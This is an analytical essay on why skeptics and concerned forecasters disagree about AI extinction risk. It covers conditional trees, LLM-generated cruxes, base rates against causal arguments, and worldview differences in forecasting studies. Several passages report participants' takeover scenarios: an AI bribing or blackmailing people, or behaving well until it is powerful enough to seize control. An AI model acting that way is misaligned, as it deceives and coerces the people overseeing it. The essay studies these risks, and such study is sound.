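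The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people who disagree may be "thinking with different primitives", so a shared list of conditional questions won't show where they disagree. One remedy it offers is to use an opponent's model with one's own probabilities. If a skeptic using Yael's steps arrived at 15%, the dispute would mostly be about which steps to include. If the skeptic still got 0.1%, it would be about the probabilities.

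Given these problems, it is reasonable to say that 22 people failed to find a strong shared crux, but not that none exists. If one does, vague wording and missing combinations seem the most likely reasons they missed it.

### Conditional trees

If a more careful search finds better questions, the first search probably missed some. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another search for such questions by the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events in which the outcome of each event changes the probability of those that follow. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and then for events that would substantially change that probability.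 Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though for some events this probability assumed that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how much each would change their forecasts. They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

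The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and society responding ineffectively, captured 6.34% of the maximum. The best question for 2030 captured 3.55% and was about whether AI systems would take important powers away from people, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best platform question captured 0.28%.

These scores look better than the skeptics' 1.15% in the 2023 study, but they are averages over eight people, and one impressionable forecaster can raise an average much more than a median. McCaslin and colleagues were also measuring how informative the questions were to superforecasters, and a question can be informative without narrowing a disagreement. They found weak evidence of the same split as in 2023: superforecasters were drawn to concrete harms, while experts were more interested in alignment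 and advanced capabilities. Because the experts were all very worried and the superforecasters relatively skeptical, the split may have come from either training or opinion. The interviews do show that deliberate questioning can improve on what forecasters usually discuss, but they were expensive, and the researchers suggested using language models to generate questions more cheaply.

### Questions written by machines

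Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether language models can write good cruxes. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on real events and the price serves as a probability. For each question, eight models read the same recent news articles and proposed a crux that would resolve within a 30-day window. A separate AI determined when each crux had resolved. If the market price moved from p to p′ around that moment, the model's score was

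p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This is the KL divergence again, now in bits. The market shows what happened after only one of the two answers to each crux, but the average score over many cruxes is an unbiased estimate of VOI. Cruxes that nobody could resolve scored zero, so vague cruxes did not improve a model's score.

The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that chose the moment at random. Reber and colleagues report a top score of 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for the baseline. Those scores correspond to a price moving from 50% to roughly 57% and 55%, respectively. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the best available, and newer ones would probably do better because scores closely tracked general capability. But the method needs a market that responds to news and eventually pays out, which isn't possible for a question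 about human extinction.

Another obstacle is that forecasters may not know their own cruxes. Reber and colleagues asked language models to predict which questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had the models forecast the same event many times and compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual claims on which they disagreed. The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Fewer groups contained both than when the researchers randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

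In one case, a model asked whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt predicted that its forecasts would depend on whether the company kept enough cash. By this definition, the cash isn't a crux if every forecast assesses it the same way, but a rival's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the forecasts differ on how much it matters. Missing information can't explain the whole result, because for the basketball games the models had already read all the scouting reports they would use for their forecasts.

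Reber and colleagues use "crux" in a different sense from the institute's, so the result doesn't show that the models' predicted cruxes had no VOI. All the forecasts might give Frontier the same 70% chance of keeping enough cash, and learning whether it did would still change every one of them. But the result is a reason to be wary of relying on what forecasters say would change their forecasts. People may have the same problem, since some concerned participants in the 2023 study misjudged how they would react to policy news.

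The comparison method could also help with human disagreements. Researchers could pair rationales that opponents wrote in the 2022 tournament, extract the factual claims they disagree on, and ask both writers for forecasts conditional on those claims. The search would then start from demonstrated disagreements, whereas the 2023 participants had to guess.

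## Base rates against mechanisms

The 2023 participants may have struggled to find a shared crux partly because they disagreed about what counts as evidence. The skeptics tended to ask how often anything similar had happened, while the concerned participants asked how a catastrophe would happen. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For skeptics, it was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while for concerned participants it was that people would go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

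### The inside and outside views

An inside view is an estimate based on the causal steps that could lead to a particular event. An outside view is an estimate based on the base rate, which is how often similar cases had that outcome.

The distinction came out of an embarrassing project in the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high school textbook on decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, realized that about 40% of them had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. Kahneman admits in *Beware the ‘inside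 view’* that it was a fluke the comparison was so accurate, but the team's own estimates weren't even in the right range.

People misjudge plans because plans can fail in so many ways. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of a building that will be finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, add that people tend to see their own problem as unique and so neglect statistics from past cases.

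The outside view works best when someone has kept records. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, reports that forecasts for rail projects typically overestimate demand by 51%. Planners have used Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects to correct estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram.

There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a base rate. Even Kahneman and Tversky thought that some problems, such as predicting when someone would find a cure for leukemia, were essentially unique, so experts had to rely entirely on the details of the case. A concerned forecaster could cite this view to defend reasoning from mechanisms instead of base rates.

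### Which cases are similar

The cases used for an outside view are its reference class. The reference-class problem is that every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the event itself shows which one to use. To predict a novel's sales, a publisher could look at books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data, but its members may have little in common with the novel.

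For AI, a forecast can depend almost entirely on which historical comparison the forecaster chooses. Participants in the 2023 study mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the economic growth that followed other new technologies, earlier technology scares, and the species that died out after humans arrived.

Humanity's survival so far seems the most natural class for a skeptic. One way to turn it into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace began by treating every possible rate, from 0% to 100% per trial, as equally likely. If an event has never happened in n trials, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m is then

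m / (n + m + 1)

Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and in 2023 there were 77 years left until 2100. Counting each year as a trial gives a 77/300,078 chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.026%. Shorter records give very different results.

| Record without an extinction | Years by 2023 | Chance by 2100, counting in years | Chance by 2100, counting in 77-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|
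| Since modern humans appeared | 300,000 | 0.026% | 0.026% |
| Since the first nuclear weapons | 78 | 49% | 33% |
| Since AI research began in 1956 | 67 | 53% | 35% |
| Since AI surpassed humans in general | 0 | 99% | 50% |

Changing the unit of time doesn't affect the estimate from the longest record, but it greatly changes the estimates from the short ones. Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first trial, whether that trial lasts one year or 77. The shorter the record, the more the estimate depends on this assumption. The 53% figure isn't credible, but the calculation shows how little anyone can learn from 67 uneventful years.

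The long record of human survival isn't much help either, because it contains no years in which people shared the world with a more capable AI. Humanity would have survived until now whether such an AI would certainly kill everyone or be harmless, so the record's likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. The record does show that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out humanity, which is a good reason for the very low estimates that both groups in the 2022 tournament gave for natural causes.

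Wesley, a concerned participant, made a similar point to Blake, a skeptic, on a call. Wesley described a car with a stuck accelerator and no working brakes. The driver is still steering, and someone who forecasts only from the past would say the car probably won't crash because it hasn't yet. Blake replied that the concerned side was predicting a crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. The period to 2100 is tiny on a geological scale, and Blake suspected that people chose it because it matches a human lifetime. This objection is good if the danger is the same in every century, but much weaker if the danger depends on a technology that people are building now.

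Another possible reference class is earlier technology scares, such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, which came up in the study. Suppose a skeptic lists 20 warnings that a technology would end humanity, none of which came true. Laplace's rule gives the next warning a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, of coming true. Reaching the skeptics' 0.1% would take 998 false alarms. The class is also hard to interpret because people may have prevented some disasters by heeding the warnings. James, a skeptic, called this the warning paradox and said his forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high.

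Concerned participants preferred to look at what happened to species that met a more capable one. Many large mammal species on most continents died out after people arrived, and no other human species survives. But people have lived alongside ants and cockroaches without exterminating them. Blake argued that nobody in their right mind would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

The base rate from this class also depends on the unit of time. Suppose half the species in it died out at a steady rate over 5,000 years. The base rate is 50% per encounter, but about 1.1% over 77 years. A concerned forecaster would say an AI could act much faster than Stone Age hunters. This may be true, but it is a claim about mechanism, so the forecaster is using the inside view again.

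### Two chains of unlikely steps

Many skeptics thought extinction would require several steps, any of which could fail. Developers would have to build an extremely capable AI, the AI would have to have goals incompatible with human survival, and it would have to overcome everyone who resisted. Three of the eleven skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the other side.

Concerned participants reversed the argument. Teshi, one of them, called the skeptics' approach "default-success" because it assumes humanity survives unless a list of things all go wrong. Teshi's own approach was "default-failure", which assumes humanity dies out unless a list of things all go right. Each side can apply Kahneman and Tversky's example of the late building, skeptics to an AI takeover and concerned forecasters to humanity's survival.

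The choice greatly changes the estimate, even when none of the inputs looks extreme. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a probability of 30%, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

A forecaster can also push either result down by listing more steps. To avoid this, they need to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. If an AI far more capable than people would make the later failures easy, the 30% might apply only to the first step and 90% to each of the other three, which would raise the probability of extinction from 0.8% to about 22%. Since the probabilities of extinction and survival must add up to 100%, organizers could ask every forecaster to do the calculation both ways. Anyone who got 0.8% by one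 method and 59% by the other would learn that at least some of their estimates were wrong.

The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general. Blake thought that theories usually fail when tested against reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus, another skeptic, had grown suspicious of thought experiments after discussing them at college. Stella, a concerned participant, gave perhaps the best version of this objection when summarizing the other side, which was that arguments with many steps, vague concepts such as "intelligence" and no direct evidence form a reference class, and arguments in that class are often wrong.

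Wesley denied that the case for concern was long or convoluted. In Wesley's account, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. This argument is short, but it leaves open whether such a system would want to kill everyone, which was one of the skeptics' main doubts.

One of the study's forecasting questions shows how differently the two groups valued theory. It asked about a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance of appearing by 2030. If it did, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%. The skeptics' median wouldn't change, although seven of the ten who answered would lower their own forecasts. But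 the concerned group would have chosen the experts who judged the solution, so the answers also reflect how much each group trusted those experts.

The call between Blake and Wesley ended in confusion over the same issue. Blake agreed that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, yet put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people would turn out fine in 99% of those, since hardly any random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would contain living humans.

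Blake could answer that the future won't be a random arrangement of atoms, because it will develop from a present in which billions of people are trying to stay alive, as people did through every previous surprise. But this answer again relies on humanity's record of survival, which Wesley considers nearly irrelevant to AI.

### Weighing a theory against a record

Most forecasters use both views to some extent. Kahneman and Tversky proposed combining them by starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward the expert's own estimate, going further the better such estimates have predicted outcomes. For example, suppose books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a predictability of 0.6. The corrected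 forecast is then 60% of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, or 8,800.

The same formula can combine two probabilities:

p = w × inside + (1 − w) × outside

Here w is the weight on the inside view, which can be understood as the forecaster's probability that the causal argument is sound. Suppose two people agree that the inside view gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and the outside view gives 0.1%, but one sets w to 0.05 and the other to 0.6. The table shows their forecasts before and after both accept a new argument that raises one of the two estimates.

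| | At first | Inside view rises to 50% | Outside view rises to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.05 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.95% |
| w = 0.6 | 24% | 30% | 24.4% |
| Gap in points | 21.9 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Log-odds gap | 2.69 | 2.78 | 2.36 |

A good argument about how AI could cause a catastrophe widens the disagreement between two forecasters, even though both understand it and find it equally convincing. The forecaster who trusts such arguments raises their probability by six percentage points, and the other raises theirs by half a point. The gap grows by a quarter when measured in percentage points, but only very slightly in log-odds.

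An argument about base rates has the opposite effect, because it matters most to the person who relies on them. If both people accepted a base rate of 1%, the log-odds gap would shrink by about 12%. A concerned forecaster might therefore persuade a skeptic more effectively by arguing about reference classes than by describing another way AI could kill everyone.

Differences in the weight forecasters gave to inside estimates can't easily explain the whole disagreement in the 2023 study. A skeptic who accepted an inside estimate of 40% and still ended at 0.12% would have to give that estimate a weight of at most 0.3%, which is implausibly small. More likely, many skeptics had low inside estimates too. Gus, for example, gave only a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, before considering whether it could succeed. Gus also thought that a few other skeptics would find even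 15% too high.

The result also depends on how people average the two views. If they average the log-odds, a weight of 0.05 gives 0.14%, close to the skeptics' final median, and a weight of 0.6 gives 4.7%. People probably don't do either calculation in their heads, so the model is more useful for showing why a sound argument can fail to produce agreement than for estimating anyone's actual weight.

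### Whether anything can settle the weights

Kahneman and Tversky would set the weight by comparing an expert's past predictions with what happened. Without such records, they would ask the expert to compare the problem with others whose predictability is known, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature or stock prices. Neither method gives a clear answer for extinction. No forecaster has a record of predicting it. A skeptic would probably say it is about as predictable as stock prices, and a concerned forecaster would see no reason to accept that comparison.

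This is the main reason to think that no amount of argument will remove the disagreement. Wesley concluded on the call that forecasting questions couldn't resolve most of it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why some people default to theory and others to reference classes, but they mention training, personality and social incentives as possible influences. If temperament determines how much weight people give to each, exchanging arguments about AI won't change that weight.

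It would also be a problem for anyone basing policy on these probabilities. In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as a Normal Technology) published an essay called "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". The results above give that claim some support, since Laplace's rule alone can yield anything from 0.026% to 99%. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Still, governments can't avoid the question by refusing to use a number, because if they do nothing, they are acting as if the risk were low or nothing could be done about it.

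Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, replied to the essay in *Science and speculation* (May 2026). She strongly disagrees with it about the risk itself but has more sympathy for its position than most people who share her concern do. She compares science to a court, which excludes some perfectly good evidence so that people can agree on what remains. She thinks governments that relaxed this standard would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

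But this standard makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. She thinks a similar delay with AI could well be fatal, so she proposes replacing speculation with evidence as fast as possible. She argues that people will never agree about priors but can agree about evidence strong enough to outweigh those differences.

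There are signs that this disagreement can be reduced. Researchers can at least use questions that have already resolved to test how much weight the inside view deserves. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of questions, although they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Organizers could ask forecasters for separate inside and outside estimates on hundreds of questions about unprecedented events, then calculate which weight on the inside view would have given the best scores. The answer might not carry over to human extinction, but if the best weight turned out to be 0.5, a skeptic who uses 0.05 would need to justify the difference.

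People can also argue productively about reference classes, as when the concerned participant revised their forecast over extinctions caused by humans. The comparison with ants nearly produced a shared crux about how difficult it would be for an AI to exterminate people. Flint, a skeptic, thought an AI was unlikely to make the enormous effort needed. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the AI could do this with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would, and Claire, another skeptic, thought people might exterminate ants too if it took so little effort. Pascal said he would change his own forecast if he became convinced that exterminating people would always be difficult for an AI.

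New data could create better reference classes. Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can count the smaller disasters, and their frequency might indicate the risk of larger ones. A concerned forecaster could object that an AI takeover isn't just a bigger version of an industrial accident. An AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, in which case a low count of small disasters would be falsely reassuring.

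Demonstrations are more promising because they turn part of a theory into something people have seen. In 2023, the median skeptic's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if the question about evaluators and self-copying AI had resolved yes, and to 1.5% if an AI had autonomously influenced the result of an election. Those skeptics distrusted the theory but were willing to raise their forecasts tenfold or more if parts of it came true.

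Cotra points out that people once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them work without supervision. Developers have since done all three, so nobody needs theory to answer those questions any more. But new evidence can go out of date quickly. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their usual tasks without AI.

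## Differing worldviews and expectations about timing

A preference for base rates or for causal arguments may reflect a broader outlook that also shapes a person's views on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues thought many of the disagreements in the 2023 study of AI risk went beyond AI, and they describe them as differences of worldview. However, people can easily apply that term to any disagreement that argument fails to remove.

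The idea of a worldview becomes testable if we define it as a set of background expectations that predicts a person's answers to unrelated questions. If two people's worldviews differ in this sense, someone who knows only their nuclear war forecasts should have a good chance of guessing which of them worries more about AI.

### Pessimism about several risks at once

In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the estimates "highly correlated" across topics but gives no coefficient. Differing worldviews would produce this pattern, but there are several other possible explanations.

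People may use the probability scale differently. If two forecasters both think every risk is remote, but one writes "remote" as 1% and the other as 0.01%, they will differ a hundredfold on every question while expecting the same future. Some skeptics in the 2023 study chose their numbers loosely. One, who had been hedging upward partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, went down only from 0.2% to 0.1%, although an estimate based on a series of related questions was about a hundred times lower.

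The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same tiny probability for extinction from natural causes, so differences in how people use numbers can't easily explain the gap between the two groups. Those differences may still explain much of the variation within each group.

The correlation could also come from pooling superforecasters with experts. If every superforecaster had given 0.38% for AI extinction and 0.074% for nuclear extinction, and every expert had given 3% and 0.55%, the two forecasts would be perfectly correlated across all participants, but among the experts alone, knowing one forecast would not help predict the other.

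A commenter under the institute's announcement guessed that people worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, which might work like a strong prior that the world is dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the 2023 skeptics met deadlines more often and answered email more readily, which suggests they were more conscientious. If personality does matter, it may be a cause of differing worldviews more than a separate explanation for the disagreement.

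The three risks are also partly related. Someone who expects powerful AI may also expect people to use it to design a virus, or expect it to upset the military balance and start a nuclear war. Blake, one of the skeptics, found it hard to imagine any disaster on that scale this century, other than an asteroid strike, without a major AI component. Ordinary reasoning about causes would link such a forecaster's estimates.

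A general worldview should also affect forecasts about the next few years, but in the XPT it mostly didn't. The same commenter quotes the working paper's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the people most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run questions. That counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which worried people expect everything to happen faster. The two sides' disagreement had more to do with catastrophe or the distant future.

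### When AI would become dominant

The two groups in the 2023 study agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that a panel of economists would judge to outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The two groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to become dominant. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

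Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' rationales and called three skeptics to find out what they expected to happen in between. Skeptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to come much later than cognitive ones, and thought AI might run out of useful training data. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

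The date clearly mattered to some skeptics. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Another skeptic assumed that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, but expected it to have absorbed human values by then.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

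| When at least one of these harms happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group puts the chance of serious harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. In log-odds, the gap between the groups is 1.88 for the period before 2100 and only 0.44 for the whole thousand years. The thousand-year gap may be smaller still, because medians don't have to add up to 100%. Summing the first three rows instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics.

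The skeptics are more worried than the concerned group about the period after 2100. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, the skeptics' medians imply roughly a 35% chance of serious harm over the following centuries, compared with about 6% for the concerned group. Concerned participants seem to think powerful AI will either cause serious harm soon after it is built or prove safe, while skeptics seem to think the danger will last for centuries. If the groups had disagreed only about when powerful AI would arrive, the skeptics' risk should have been concentrated in some later period, but it was spread much more evenly.

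### Why this is only partial agreement

The survey covered outcomes much broader than extinction, and the two groups considered different ones most likely. For the period before 2100, the organizers asked about each harm separately. Extinction accounts for 15.5 of the 23.5 percentage points in the concerned group's medians, or about two thirds. For the skeptics, it accounts for 0.06 of about 7.6 points, or less than 1%. The skeptics gave their highest probability, 4%, to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, for instance to run a global surveillance state. That was twice the concerned group's figure.

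Bringing the skeptics' dates forward would therefore do little to settle the argument about extinction. If all of their 30% fell before 2100 and extinction made up the same small share of it, their forecast for extinction would be about 0.2%, still far below the concerned group's. This calculation is crude because skeptics may expect extinction to be a larger share of the danger in later centuries, when AI is more capable, and the organizers asked about those centuries only for all the harms together.

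The groups also remained far apart on the probability that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with medians of 32% and 1%. This gap is 3.84 in log-odds, about two thirds of the initial gap on existential catastrophe.

The 30% and 40% come from a single survey, with no earlier answers to compare them with, so they show that the groups were closer on a different question, not that anyone persuaded anyone. The answers may also be similar because forecasters know so little about the next thousand years. Gus, a skeptic, considered long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable, and two people who both have very little idea could easily both write down something like a third.

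### Four disagreements about the long run

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four long-run expectations: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

On goals, skeptics argued that deception and violence have serious drawbacks. Ash pointed out that predators are careful about what they attack because fighting is risky and uses energy. Stella, from the concerned group, thought that someone would eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal with no limits, and that an AI kept safe only by restrictions on what it could do would be unable to stop that system.

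Skeptics named specific places to show how difficult it would be to kill everyone. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that has no road access. Ike calculated that if only the rural subsistence farmers of Papua New Guinea survived, more than seven million people would remain. Pascal, a concerned participant, answered that an AI might first spend years winning public support and developing the world until few people lived out of reach.

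James compared society's response to that of an immune system, which reacts once something harmful appears. Riley, on the concerned side, noted that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that the world had come close to nuclear war several times. Riley also thought a company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it had a much larger chance of becoming rich.

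Four moderate disagreements like these can produce a very large gap. Suppose one person gives each of four necessary steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each step 17.5%. They differ fourfold on each step, but their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.7⁴, or 24%, and 0.175⁴, or 0.09%. If they agreed completely on one step, they would still be 64-fold apart. If the real disagreement has this structure, an exchange could settle one of the four questions and still leave the overall probabilities far apart.

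### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of arguments, drawn from statements about AI risk by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The September 2026 version covers 1,943 conclusions from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations of what is desirable.

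The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments from speakers who had never met. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 pairs. For each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled another one first.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
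|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% of the roots of disagreement, while causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds. For example, AI researcher Yann LeCun and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and failures that allow no second chance.

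An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* had only four types of premise, with no separate type for forecasts. It traced the dispute to causal premises about "design vs. emergence". Optimists see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect unforeseen abilities and failures to emerge. The newer version keeps this contrast but shows that expectations about the future matter too. Both versions find little moral conflict over existential risk.

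This fits the four long-run differences well, since the first is a forecast and the others are largely about causes. It fits less well with a single worldview about human foresight. The podcast's pessimists doubt that developers can foresee what AI will do, but Blake also thought the world was too complex to predict, which made him distrust predictions of doom.

Podcast arguments are an imperfect substitute for forecasters' reasons. Guests speak to an audience, some of them run AI companies, and a guest who reaches an "optimistic" conclusion might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 5%. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasons people express need not match their private reasoning. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to infer. Evaluations were the type of premise most often left unstated, so the analysis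 could miss conflicts over values.

Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers these unstated premises, and that the 2023 study also found no moral conflict underlying the disagreement. The 2023 study offers limited support, because it had only 22 participants and its organizers were mainly looking for events that would change forecasts. The podcast analysis is good evidence about which claims divide public advocates, but it can't show how much each claim contributes to anyone's probability.

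### Whether "worldview" explains anything

So far, the term "worldview" mostly names the disagreement without explaining it. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the skeptics' worldview largely from the arguments skeptics gave for their low AI forecasts, so using it to explain those forecasts is circular. They also argue that people who disagreed only about facts would have changed their minds when they learned new facts, but they concede that participants got little new evidence from the discussions. Differing priors about AI, without a broader difference in worldview, would explain the lack of movement in forecasts just as well.

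An explanation would need a measure of worldview that doesn't depend on AI. Before a debate, organizers could ask how quickly new energy sources will spread, how often governments will contain epidemics, and how long current borders will last. They could also ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, to measure how each person uses small numbers. They could then fit

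L = a + bW + cS + e

where L is the log-odds of a person's AI forecast, W is a score from the unrelated questions, S measures how far the person overstates small known risks, and e is whatever remains. The constants a, b and c come from the data. If b fell to about zero once S was in the equation, the apparent worldview would mostly be a habit with numbers. If b stayed large, worldview would at least predict who worries about AI.

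A link between forecasters' worldviews and their forecasts wouldn't show whose worldview is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the XPT between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. The link also wouldn't show that worldview causes the forecast, since personality or training could produce both. Organizers could test this by having people debate a general expectation, such as how fast new technologies spread, without mentioning AI. If those who changed their minds also changed their AI forecasts more than people who had debated something irrelevant, that would be good evidence that worldview is a cause.

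## Confirmation, group loyalty and deference to peers

However people first arrived at their forecasts, they may keep them because they mostly look for reasons to do so. Karger and colleagues favor this explanation in their 2025 article on the XPT. They think the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had been ideal Bayesians, but is less so if they were boundedly rational, meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts. One shortcut is to look for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. The prospect of being proved wrong normally discourages this. Someone who forecasts next year's inflation will soon see the answer, and so has reason to ask how the forecast could be mistaken. That incentive is missing for forecasts about 2100, which can't be checked for decades.

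Karger and colleagues couldn't watch people search for evidence, so they looked for patterns that a habit of seeking supporting evidence should produce. If feedback restrains people, those with strong views should give extreme forecasts mainly on long-range questions. And if they have mostly seen supporting evidence, they should overestimate how many others share their conclusion. The people most worried about AI fit both patterns. Their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but their short-range forecasts were not, and they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

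### Forecasts that nobody will check

Differing priors would also produce extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Forecasters estimating what an AI model will cost to train in two years have plenty of recent data, which should bring them to similar answers whatever their priors. They have no such data for 2100, so their priors matter much more. A fair-minded person could therefore give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

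The pattern also depends on how one measures extremeness, as the XPT's final medians for AI-caused extinction show.

| Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 5.30 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 2.09 |

The groups are further apart on later deadlines when the gap is measured in percentage points, as the confirmation account predicts, but they are furthest apart on the earliest deadline when it is measured in log-odds. This is an imperfect test because it compares experts with superforecasters rather than more worried people with less worried ones. The 2030 question also provides hardly any feedback, since an expert who said 0.02% gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.00000004 if humanity survives.

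A better test would change the feedback and keep the deadline the same. Organizers could tell a random half of the forecasters that they will have to defend their reasoning about 2100 before a critical panel. If a lack of accountability encourages people to look for confirmation, that half should consider more opposing arguments and give less extreme forecasts. Researchers could also use the tournament's five million words to check whether the same person mentions fewer opposing considerations when writing about 2100 than when writing about 2024.

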